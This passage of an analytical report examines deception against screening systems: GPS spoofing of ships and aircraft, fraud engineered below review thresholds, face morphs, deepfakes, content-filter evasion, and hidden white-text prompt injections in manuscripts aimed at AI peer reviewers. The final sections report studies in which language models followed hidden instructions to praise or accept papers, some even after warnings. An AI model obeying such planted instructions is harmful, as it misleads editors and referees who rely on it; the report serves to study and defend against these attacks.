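| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appeared on radar about where the chief officer expected one, but glare kept him from seeing it | He took it for the expected buoy; it was probably a different one |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
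| By 22:00 | The next expected buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Minutes after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The red lights were on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the Boston shipping lanes. The second officer said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He assumed that the radar had failed to pick it up. The master visited the bridge repeatedly and asked about the buoys, but he checked the ship's progress on the same map display, so the second officer's false answer removed his best chance of finding the error.

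Checking more often would have helped only if the officers had used a different source and believed it. The NTSB thought that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded them that a second source was unnecessary. A radar set to a range of 12 miles instead of 6 would have shown Nantucket.

Shipbuilders later made the loss of satellite signals more obvious and fitted backup receivers as standard. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that neither change would stop a spoofer, because the signals would not appear to be lost and the backup would receive the same false signals. The US Coast Guard abandoned Loran-C in 2010, so a ship in the same waters today cannot use it for the independent check that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers neglected.

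### Alarms that crews learn to work around

On earlier voyages of the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which set off the position alarm and made the radar map jump about. The officers learned by trial and error which buttons kept the map steady until the signal returned. The NTSB believed they came to depend on this alarm as their sign of GPS trouble. When the cable came loose and the alarm stayed silent, they saw no reason to look at the receiver.

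Someone had also left the ship's depth alarm at zero, the setting crews used in port to stop it sounding constantly. At its usual setting of 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

*MARCO POLO* (2025), a report by the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, describes a similar accident almost 30 years later. The ferry *Marco Polo* was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn on 22 October 2023 when a fault in a GPS receiver set off several alarms on the bridge at 02:00, during a change of watch. The alarms repeated for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged all of them but took no further action, although they could have switched to a second, working GPS receiver.

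The departing officer had seen such faults before and assumed his replacement knew what to do. When the lookout reported that one radar had no position, the new officer saw nothing wrong on the other screens and decided the problem was limited to that radar. The electronic chart was by then using dead reckoning.

The chart showed the *Marco Polo* drifting two degrees to the right, but it was actually drifting two to three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of that size moves a ship sideways at about 1.3 knots, or more than two and a half miles in two hours. The ship should have passed east of the island of Hanö, but it passed on the landward side.

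The ship hit a shoal at 05:13. Vibrations shook it for about 20 seconds, and its speed fell from 17 to 9 knots. The master came to the bridge, saw on the chart that the ship was on its route, and continued. Eleven minutes later it ran aground for good. The chart now showed it drifting in water 30 metres deep, so the master reported a loss of propulsion and asked for tugs. He called the rescue centre an hour after the second grounding, and the operator there could see from the ship's AIS track that it had passed on the wrong side of the island. The accident caused a major spill of heavy fuel oil.

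The Swedish investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after the loss of GPS, reliance on a single method, and poor training. Past false alarms may also have contributed, but that is an interpretation of the departing officer's account. The failure to recognise that the ship had run aground is harder to attribute to false alarms. The crew explained even violent vibrations and flooded tanks in a way that fitted the displayed position.

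An attacker could exploit the same habits. In waters with frequent jamming, officers will see many alarms that clear by themselves. An attacker can then cause one more loss of signal and send a false position after it.

### The groundings and collisions of 2025

Accidents near conflict zones have made spoofing a practical concern, but the public evidence on their causes varies in quality. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the shipping-intelligence firm Windward considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported a firmer conclusion from the tracking firm Pole Star Global, that GPS interference had caused the grounding. The ship's operator had not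 publicly confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

The firms relied largely on AIS data. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that before the accident the ship's broadcast position made large jumps and at one point was about 80 kilometres inland. This is good evidence that something interfered with the ship's receiver, but it does not show what the officers saw on their radar, which instruments they used, or whether they believed the false position.

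The size of the jumps makes simple deference less likely. An officer whose chart shows the ship in the desert knows the position is wrong. The danger is then that the crew has no reliable position among shoals and is distracted by dealing with the problem. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes the crew as disoriented, which fits this explanation, but the account comes from an academic researcher, not from the accident's investigators. A small, plausible error just before the grounding would match the yacht trial more closely, and the public AIS data do not show which of these happened.

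The evidence is weaker still for the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which collided off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025, during a surge in electronic interference. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the UAE energy ministry, citing preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships and drew no link to interference. Frontline, the owner of *Front Eagle*, told Lloyd's List that the collision was unrelated to the regional conflict and promised a full investigation. The security firm Ambrey also said the cause was not security-related, according to DW.

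An officer can misjudge a crossing because another ship's AIS position is false, so misjudgement does not rule out interference, but this does not show that interference occurred. Faragher nevertheless told a conference in early 2026 that satellite interference had caused two groundings and one collision in 2025, at a combined cost of close to $100 million. If he meant these tankers, he made a stronger claim than the UAE ministry did.

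### Interference in 2026

The US-Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, interference disrupted the navigation systems of more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to the data firm Windward. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that some systems placed ships at airports or a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 1,735 events affecting 655 ships by 3 March, each typically lasting three or four hours. Windward's one-day count of ships is much higher, so the two firms probably define a disrupted ship differently.

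Commercial ships were affected incidentally, by military forces interfering with satellite signals to divert drones and missiles. Because the false positions were not designed to look plausible to a ship's officer, counts of affected ships are weak evidence of how often a crew would follow a carefully planned false position. Later in the year, RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) publicised research by Georgia Tech on how widespread such interference had become.

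Crews can cope with conspicuous interference in good conditions. On the night of 29 January 2026, officers on seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, noticed GPS outages and reported them to the local traffic service within an hour. The AIS track of one container ship briefly implied a speed of over 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that the weather was clear, that every affected ship reached port safely, and that officials identified a GPS test as the likely cause.

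MSCIO (2025), a naval reporting centre, has advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional navigation without electronics. These methods would help against both jamming and spoofing, as long as officers still practise them.

### False positions and false warnings in aircraft

Pilots face the same interference with less time to respond. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the air traffic control industry association CANSO, describes a rapid rise in interference since late 2023, with thousands of events a day worldwide. In one event, an aircraft climbed 500 feet past its intended level. No other aircraft was above it, and controllers guided it to a safe landing.

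IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, lists flying into terrain, mid-air collision and runway accidents as the main risks. Terrain is a particular problem because modern aircraft compare their position with a stored map of the ground and warn the pilots if they are too low. A false position can trigger an unnecessary warning or suppress a necessary one.

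After enough false warnings, pilots may start to ignore them. Suppose, for illustration, that only one terrain warning in 1,000 is true, an unnecessary climb costs $2,000 and a crash costs $200 million. A pilot who ignored every warning would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but climbing is worthwhile whenever more than one warning in 100,000 is true. The pilot should therefore still climb, although experience will seem to favour ignoring the warning. A sudden climb in crowded airspace also has its own risks.

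Losing the position altogether may also be dangerous. On 14 May 2026, a medical aircraft hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* reports that the pilots were attempting an instrument approach on a moonless night. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that military jamming disrupted the aircraft's GPS and that the pilots had received warnings to expect it.

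The jamming may have been a safety measure. Some tests at the nearby White Sands range involve spoofing, and Humphreys explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* that the Army surrounds these tests with powerful jammers so that the false signals do not mislead civilian aircraft. He thinks the medical flight probably encountered this jamming. The Army is choosing to leave pilots with no satellite position rather than a false one, which is reasonable if they notice the loss and have another way to navigate. The NTSB has not determined why the aircraft crashed and expects to publish its final report in 2027.

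## Case records of fraud, false identities and evaded content filters

A bank or passport office that receives a million applications cannot show each one to a person, so software chooses which ones staff see. If an attacker keeps an application out of that selection, no staff member has a chance to notice the deception, whereas the officers on a spoofed ship can at least see the false position on a screen.

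### Cases that no reviewer sees

In a typical screening pipeline, a model gives every case a risk score. Staff review the cases that score above a threshold, and the organisation accepts the rest automatically.

Where the line is set often depends on how many cases the staff can handle. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a passport agency that uses software to find manipulated photographs. The agency might set the line high enough that its review team can handle each day's false alarms, but Ngan and Grother acknowledge that a higher line also lets more manipulated photographs through.

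Suppose a lender receives 1,000,000 applications and sends the 20,000 riskiest to reviewers. A fraud ring submits 1,000 applications that look ordinary, and all of them score too low to be reviewed. The check rate q for these applications is zero, so reviewers would stop none of them even if their catch rate c were 100%.

The lender could also audit a random 1 per cent of the other 980,000 applications. That would add 9,800 cases to the reviewers' work, an increase of about half. The audit would include about 10 of the engineered applications. Auditors who catch half of them would find 5, and the other 995 would succeed.

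The audit is still useful for detecting an attack. It has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 engineered applications, although the chance falls to about 39 per cent for a ring that submits only 100. Lowering the review threshold to cover another 9,800 cases would take as much work and might find none, because engineered applications may score no higher than honest ones. Random checks are favoured in the inspection game for a similar reason.

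Five finds suggest that the campaign includes about 500 applications that auditors would recognise, but chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 160 to 1,170. If the five share a phone number or a document template, staff can search the remaining applications for the same detail, which could stop far more fraud than the audit itself.

The lender also records an undetected fraud as a good application, at least until the borrower stops paying. If the lender trains its next model on those records, the model learns to treat such applications as safe.

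### How attackers find the line

An attacker seldom knows a model's rules but can learn about them by probing, which means making repeated attempts to find out what passes. Every approval or refusal reveals a little information, and an attacker who changes one detail at a time can work out which details matter.

Firms detect probing by comparing attempts, since each one may look harmless alone. They can link applications that come from the same device, address or bank account, and look for near-copies that differ in one detail. They can also check whether scores bunch just below the cutoff. If about 120 applications a month normally score in a narrow band there, random variation would rarely push the number above 145, so a month with 200 deserves a closer look. An attacker who aims well below the cutoff would not cause this bunching.

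Firms can make probing less informative by limiting the number of attempts, delaying the answer or giving vague reasons for a refusal. These measures also affect honest people who retry because a photograph was blurred or they mistyped their income. A patient attacker can spread attempts over many false identities, which makes the attempts harder to link but costs more.

### Gaming and honest adaptation

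Honest applicants also change their behaviour to pass. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, in which the people being classified know something about the rule and can change what it measures. The theory assumes that people change their score whenever they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least τ. Approval is worth G to the applicant, and each extra point costs k. An applicant with score x will then raise it to the line if

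k(τ − x) ≤ G, or x ≥ τ − G/k

With τ = 100, G = $500 and k = $20, everyone who starts at 75 or above will reach 100.

Whether this harms the lender depends on how people gain the points. Paying off a credit card raises the score and makes an applicant more likely to repay the loan. Borrowing money from a cousin for a week to make a bank statement look healthier raises the score equally but leaves the chance of repayment unchanged. The useful distinction is therefore whether the change affects the chance of repayment, whatever the applicant intended.

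If the extra points come mostly from gaming, the lender can raise the line by G/k, to 125. Only people who started at 100 or above will then find it worthwhile to reach the line. But an applicant with an honest score of 105, which met the original line, must now spend $400 to reach the new one.

Raising the cutoff does little against forgery. If altering a bank statement costs $50 whatever balance it shows, an applicant can reach 125 as cheaply as 100. The lender would do better to get the balance directly from the applicant's bank.

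### One photograph for two faces

Reviewers do see many identity checks, and experiments show how well they perform. A face morph is a photograph that blends two or more people's faces. A person without a criminal record can apply for a passport using a morph of their own face and a wanted person's. If the passport office accepts the photograph, both people may be able to travel on the same passport. Because the passport is genuine, its watermarks and other security features will not reveal the fraud. A morph is falsified evidence, because a careful officer who compares the photograph with the traveller sees a real resemblance.

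Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 people to play passport officers and compare a traveller's photograph with the one in a passport. The participants accepted 68 per cent of the morphs that blended the traveller's face equally with another person's. After a warning about morphs, another 42 people accepted only 21 per cent.

The warning worked partly because those morphs had visible flaws, such as the ghostly outline of another face. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues edited such flaws out for *Face morphing attacks* (2019). Participants who practised on pairs of images with feedback then picked out the morph 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. In another test, people who had read tips on spotting morphs were right about 57 per cent of the time and people without tips about 54 per cent, a difference that chance could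 explain.

Kramer and colleagues also ran a live test. Students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each a passport-sized photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" They then gave the person a sheet of tips and asked whether the image was a morph.

| Photograph shown | Accepted as the student | Called a morph after reading the tips |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
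| Morph of the student and someone else | 49% | 64% |
| Someone else | 16% | 44% |

Before the tips, only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph said the picture looked edited or artificial. The tips helped people recognise morphs, but also led them to suspect more than a third of genuine photographs.

At these rates, if an applicant submitted the other person's photograph, the passport office would accept it about 16 per cent of the time, and a border officer would then accept the other person 83 per cent of the time. With a morph, each step succeeds 49 per cent of the time. If the two steps are independent, the whole fraud would succeed roughly 13 per cent of the time with the other person's photograph and 24 per cent with a morph. An attacker could do better than this average by choosing the pair carefully, since the share of judges who accepted a match ranged from none to all, depending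 on the student and the morph.

#### Professionals who check identities

In *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested people who check identities for a living, mostly government employees from more than 40 countries. In one test, 469 of them judged whether a photograph was a morph by comparing it with a trusted photograph from a border gate. In the other, 410 judged a photograph on its own. The researchers had retouched the morphs by hand.

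Average accuracy was 64.1 per cent with the trusted photograph and 59.0 per cent without it. Accuracy is the average of the share of morphs that people detected and the share of genuine photographs that they accepted, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Job | With a trusted photograph | Single photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
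| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |

The figures for border guards may be unreliable. The paper gives exactly the same two averages for people with "other" jobs, which suggests a copying mistake, and only 30 border guards took part.

Scores with the trusted photograph varied much more between individuals than between jobs, ranging from about 20 to 99.5 per cent. Training in face comparison made no significant difference in that test. Godage and colleagues also report no significant difference between training groups for single photographs, but their p-value is 0.018, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The longest-trained group was not the best in either test, so the low p-value is little evidence for longer courses.

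Participants knew they were looking for morphs, and two-thirds of the single photographs were morphs. A passport officer who is not expecting morphs would probably find fewer.

### Software that looks for morphs

In tests by Godage and colleagues, four automated detectors did better than the human participants. But according to Ngan and Grother, detectors that examine a single photograph often do very poorly on morphs made with software they were not trained on. Detectors that compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one are more consistent.

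In a 2026 update, reported in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan said that a leading comparison-based detector would catch about 72 per cent of morphs at a rate of one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs. The most accurate face-recognition programs, which verify identity but do not look for morphs, were still highly susceptible to them.

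One false alarm per 100 genuine photographs is a lot for a large agency. If 100 of 1,000,000 renewal photographs were morphs, this detector would flag 72 morphs and about 10,000 genuine photographs. Staff who checked the flagged photographs by eye as accurately as the people given tips in the campus test would confirm 46 of the 72 morphs and wrongly accuse about 3,600 honest applicants. An agency that could investigate only 2,000 cases would have to raise the threshold for flagging a photograph, and would catch fewer morphs.

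Ngan and Grother call the prevalence of morphs unknown and difficult to measure without detection technology, so nobody knows whether 100 in a million is realistic. The cases they cite came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. They include cases in Slovenia and one, reported by *Der Spiegel* in 2018, in which activists got a photomontage into a passport.

For flagged cases, they recommend checks beyond inspection by eye. If the applicant has had a passport before, staff can compare the new photograph with all the earlier ones. Staff can also require the applicant to be photographed in person. Agencies that take every photograph themselves can keep most morphs out of the system.

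Adding a morph detector to an automatic airport gate also increases the number of honest travellers turned away. Ngan and Grother suggest that an airport might compensate by making face recognition slightly less strict, at the risk of admitting more impostors. It might also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take photographs in person, which would be reasonable as long as those countries' own procedures were secure.

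### Officers who see the algorithm's verdict

Software often compares faces before an officer does. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled pairs of faces on the screen as the same person or different people. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used a simulated system with a more realistic accuracy of 92.3 per cent and told participants that figure. The 129 participants, members of the public in the United States, saw 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. For each pair, they gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and then gave a final answer.

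The verdicts raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, still well below the system's own. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, seeing the verdict reduced the number of correct answers by 31 per cent for pairs shown for 10 seconds and by about 45 per cent for pairs shown for 2 or 5 seconds. Hua and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but the difference between speeds was not significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

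People switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 33 per cent of cases where they had been guessing, but in only 7 per cent where they had answered "definitely". An attacker would therefore prefer faces that leave the officer unsure, such as a good morph.

Like the radiologists who abandoned correct readings of mammograms, the participants had formed their own opinion before they saw the verdict. The experiment may overstate how often officers would defer to it, because the photographs of the faces had disappeared before the verdict appeared, and an officer at a desk can look again.

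Impostors are much rarer in practice than in most experiments, where half of the face pairs show different people. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about 25 per cent of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the set, and nearly 50 per cent when they made up a tenth (cited in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*).

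Mueller and colleagues made only 16 of their 160 face pairs mismatches. They used a real face-recognition program that got every pair right, and told participants that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Some participants saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch", and others saw a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody did as well as the program. But people who saw only the verdict became more likely to answer "match", the answer that lets an impostor through. The similarity score reduced this bias, because people were less swayed by the program's answer when the score was close to the cutoff.

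A score could also help officers detect morphs. Ngan and Grother explain that a morph tends to score lower than a genuine photograph of the same person, though often high enough to pass. An officer who knew the usual range for genuine photographs could treat a middling score as a warning. Ageing, injury and poor image quality also lower scores, so many of these warnings would be false.

When face recognition software searches a database for possible matches, an officer has to choose among several similar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60 per cent of the children's. Trained passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students.

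### Deepfakes and false documents at banks

Many banks let customers open accounts online by sending a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software checks that the two faces match. If an attacker supplies both a forged document and an AI-generated face, a match is not evidence of the customer's identity.

In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos, recordings or documents made with AI. Banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, and reports of suspected deepfakes began rising in 2023 and kept rising into 2024. Criminals often altered or invented identity documents to get past verification. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024), FinCEN described generative AI as a low-cost tool that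 fraudsters used to open accounts and move money through them.

This is good evidence that banks were encountering the problem, but the trend in reports is a poor measure of the trend in fraud. A bank reports only what it notices, and its suspicion may be wrong. If there were 10,000 frauds in each of two years, and banks noticed 30 per cent in the first and 45 per cent in the second, reports would rise by half although fraud had not changed. If frauds instead doubled to 20,000 in the second year while better forgeries cut the share that banks noticed to 15 per cent, reports would stay at 3,000. An alert telling banks what to look for will itself tend to increase reports.

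Credit-application fraud may also go unrecorded when the borrower is an invented person. A real person whose name is used may eventually complain to the lender or the police, but with an invented borrower nobody complains, and the lender may record the unpaid loan as an ordinary bad debt. Police figures based on victims' reports would miss such a loan, and so would a central bank's fraud figures if they relied on the lender's classification. Any official total is therefore closer to a count of discovered fraud than of all fraud, and it is least likely to include applications engineered to stay below the review threshold.

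Companies that sell identity checks also publish fraud figures, and they benefit when the threat looks large. Their data usually cover their own customers and the attempts their software flagged, which may include false alarms. A tenfold rise in deepfakes could mean an increase from 1 attempt in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Such a figure is more useful if the company states the starting rate, how it confirmed the cases and whether its detection method changed over the period.

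Morphing experiments are an imperfect guide to how well bank staff would recognise deepfakes. An invented customer has to resemble only the picture on a forged document, which is easier for the attacker than making a morph that resembles two real people. However, a bank can ask for evidence that an invented person lacks, such as a record at a government office or a visit to a branch.

### Posts that get past content filters

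Social media platforms use a similar pipeline with two score thresholds. The software removes posts above the higher threshold, sends those between the two to human moderators and leaves the rest online. People who want to publish banned material try to keep their posts below the lower threshold, for example by misspelling words, putting text inside a picture or using coded phrases.

A post of this kind must still make sense to its readers, so a moderator who sees it will often understand it too, though they may not recognise code known only to a small group. The catch rate is high but the check rate is low, the reverse of the problem with morphs.

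Moderators can add the most when cases reach them by a route that does not depend on the filter's score, such as user reports. Reports work well for harassment or scams, because the victim has a reason to complain, but badly for material that its audience wants, such as recruitment posts in a closed extremist group. Attackers can also coordinate to fill the queue with reports of thousands of harmless posts, which leaves moderators less time for each case and may delay their review of real violations.

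Probing a content filter is easier than probing a bank's checks, because posting takes little effort and the result is visible within minutes or hours. A user can publish several versions of a post and keep the wording that stays online. Platforms can link accounts that post near-copies and, once a moderator has identified a new evasion, search old posts for it.

Platform data can make filters look better than they are. Platforms commonly report a "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that they found before any user reported them. Suppose a platform removes 100 banned posts, 95 of which its software found first, while another 900 stay online unnoticed. Its proactive rate is 95 per cent, but the software found only 9.5 per cent of all 1,000 banned posts. Posts that evade both the software and users do not lower the proactive rate, because it counts only removed posts.

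A random sample gives a better estimate. Moderators examine posts chosen by chance, whatever their score, and the platform estimates what share of all posts broke the rules, or what share of all views went to such posts. If 10 in 10,000 sampled posts broke the rules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000 because of sampling error. The estimate still misses coded posts that moderators misread as harmless.

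## Audits and tests of hidden instructions in papers and job applications

Unlike a coded post, which has to make sense to people, a hidden instruction only has to reach the software. Academic referees and recruiters are natural targets because they have long documents to read, and some now ask a language model to read them first.

### Why a model obeys text that the reader cannot see

A PDF file stores the words on a page together with formatting such as their size, colour and position. A PDF viewer uses this formatting to draw the page, so a person sees only the words that stand out from the background. A language model often receives the words from a program that extracts the text and discards the formatting, so white text on a white background reaches the model like any other text in the document.

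When a referee types "assess this paper" and attaches a file, the model processes the request and the document as one sequence of text, including any instructions hidden in the document. Developers train models to follow instructions, and Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, attributes their vulnerability to hidden prompts to the models' inability to distinguish a document's content from commands planted in it. The problem became widely known in March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal webpage could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

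As with an invisible perturbation, the evidence itself stays the same, so the instruction can influence only a referee who uses a model's assessment.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Lin searched for the known phrases on 7 July and found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Journal Metrics, a blog on academic publishing, reports that the affected papers came from 14 universities in eight countries.

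Lin sorted the 18 instructions by what they asked for:

- Ten demanded a positive review, and two of these also told the model not to mention any negatives.
- Three told it to recommend acceptance.
- Two made both demands.
- Three dictated an outline of the review, with four strengths to praise and only minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention.

The outlines are probably the most dangerous, although only three papers used them. A referee may suspect a review that only praises a paper, but one with a few small criticisms looks like an ordinary favourable review.

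Lin's count is a minimum because the search could find only familiar wording, and only in papers whose public version still contained it. An author can hide an instruction in the copy sent to a conference and delete it before posting the paper. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

Later reports found hidden prompts in papers that had passed review. According to *PhantomLint* (2025), the organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, identified them in papers they had accepted. *PhantomLint* also found them in doctoral theses, student coursework and a book chapter. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that prompts for AI reviewers had appeared in published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) described how Taylor & Francis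 retracted an article from a biomechanics journal after the authors confirmed that they had inserted concealed instructions.

A hidden instruction in a published paper does not prove that it worked. The referees may have read the paper themselves and liked it.

### The defence that the text was a trap

In response to the 2025 reports, one author planned to withdraw the manuscript, and another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where a conference forbids it. The Korean university KAIST told Nikkei that it had been unaware of the practice and did not tolerate it, according to Enago, which sells editing services to researchers.

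Teachers had already set traps with hidden text, such as an invisible request for the word "banana" in an essay question, to catch students who paste the question into a chatbot. Lin argues that an honest trap in a paper would likewise expose the use of AI without benefiting the author. But the instructions in the 18 papers all asked for praise or acceptance.

Some authors do seem to have hidden prompts only to detect whether referees used a language model, and *PhantomLint* mentions one example. Authors who defend hidden prompts can also be genuinely angry about AI-written reviews. Philosophy News interviewed an author who believed that a purely AI-written review had led to a paper's rejection. The referee did not answer follow-up questions, and the editors did not assign a replacement. But an author in that position who hides a request for a positive review is seeking an advantage over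 other authors as well as protection from a careless referee.

Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct in an earlier abstract, but in the published article he or she calls it a "questionable research practice", a less serious category. Many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another without much thought.

### How AI reviewers responded in tests

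The most widely cited test is *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026), published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. Choi, Jun and colleagues wrote four versions of one urology paper, one sound and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. They then hid a sentence in white text that called the article excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. Three models reviewed each version 30 times under each condition.

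| Model | Average score without the hidden text (1 to 5) | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |

Recommendations to accept rose from 0 to nearly 100 per cent. Journal Metrics puts the upper figure between 99.2 and 100 per cent, depending on the model.

The change may have been smaller than the starting point of zero suggests. Without the hidden text, none of the models recommended accepting even the sound version, although Claude 3 Haiku gave the paper 4 out of 5. Some reviews may therefore have changed only from "minor revision" to "accept". All 30 repetitions used the same paper, so they show that the models behaved consistently, but they don't show that other papers would get the same result.

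Choi and colleagues repeated the test, this time asking the models for strict criticism. Two models still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended only minor revision for every manuscript and raised its scores. An author might prefer this outcome because an editor would find it easier to believe.

The hidden text also made the models worse at finding flaws in the methods section, where the share of reviews that found all of them fell from 56.3 to 25.6 per cent. For flaws in the results or discussion, that share was below 0.5 per cent with or without the hidden text, so a referee who relied on these models would have missed most of those flaws even without an attack. Many of the manipulated reviews mentioned at least one flaw while recommending acceptance, a contradiction that an attentive referee could notice.

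#### Instructions to reject and instructions to accept

Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, asked each of four models whether to accept or reject 90 published articles and 90 preprints on heart disease and critical care. They then hid an instruction in each manuscript to recommend the opposite and asked again. In a third round, they asked the model to disregard and report any recommendation it found inside the manuscript.

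| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Noticed the instruction when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully reduce the effect of hidden instructions, since the models still changed 76.8 per cent of their recommendations with a warning, compared with 84.4 per cent without one. DeepSeek-V3 detected the instruction in most manuscripts but still followed it.

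But the models had first recommended acceptance in 643 of 720 cases, so most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection, which an author would never request. The warning had little effect on instructions to reject, which changed 86 per cent of recommendations without it and 81 per cent with it. Instructions to accept succeeded in 58 of 77 cases (75 per cent) without the warning and 31 of 77 (40 per cent) with it. A warning therefore seems to offer some protection against the attack that authors have tried.

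Both success rates for instructions to accept may be too high. The models reviewed each manuscript only once per round and accepted most of them, so a model might have accepted some of the 77 on a second reading without any instruction.

Authors also gain less from hidden instructions when the AI reviewer already accepts most papers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, examined about 1,000 AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100 per cent, but many models accepted more than 95 per cent of papers without them. With such a model, hidden instructions can change at most five verdicts in 100. Referees who passed on the model's ordinary opinion would be a bigger problem for the conference than the hidden instructions.

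#### Null results and newer models

When Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden prompts did not change its output. Choi and colleagues did not find this protection in two of their three models, so asking for criticism helps in some cases but is not a dependable defence.

The models in the studies by Choi, Tomazini and their colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the evidence on newer models comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, who hid harmless instructions in papers shortly before the conference's deadline and found that most leading models followed them more than 80 per cent of the time. A model might still refuse an instruction to praise a paper, because such an instruction is easier to recognise as manipulation than a request to include a particular phrase.

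Authors can also influence newer models without hiding anything. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the scientific content, raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. The strongest version succeeded in about 38 per cent of cases, and in more than half of those where the AI had first suggested rejection. It took about five minutes and one dollar per paper. A scan for invisible text would not detect the rewording, and an editor would struggle to distinguish it from ordinary editing.

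### One word beside a skin lesion

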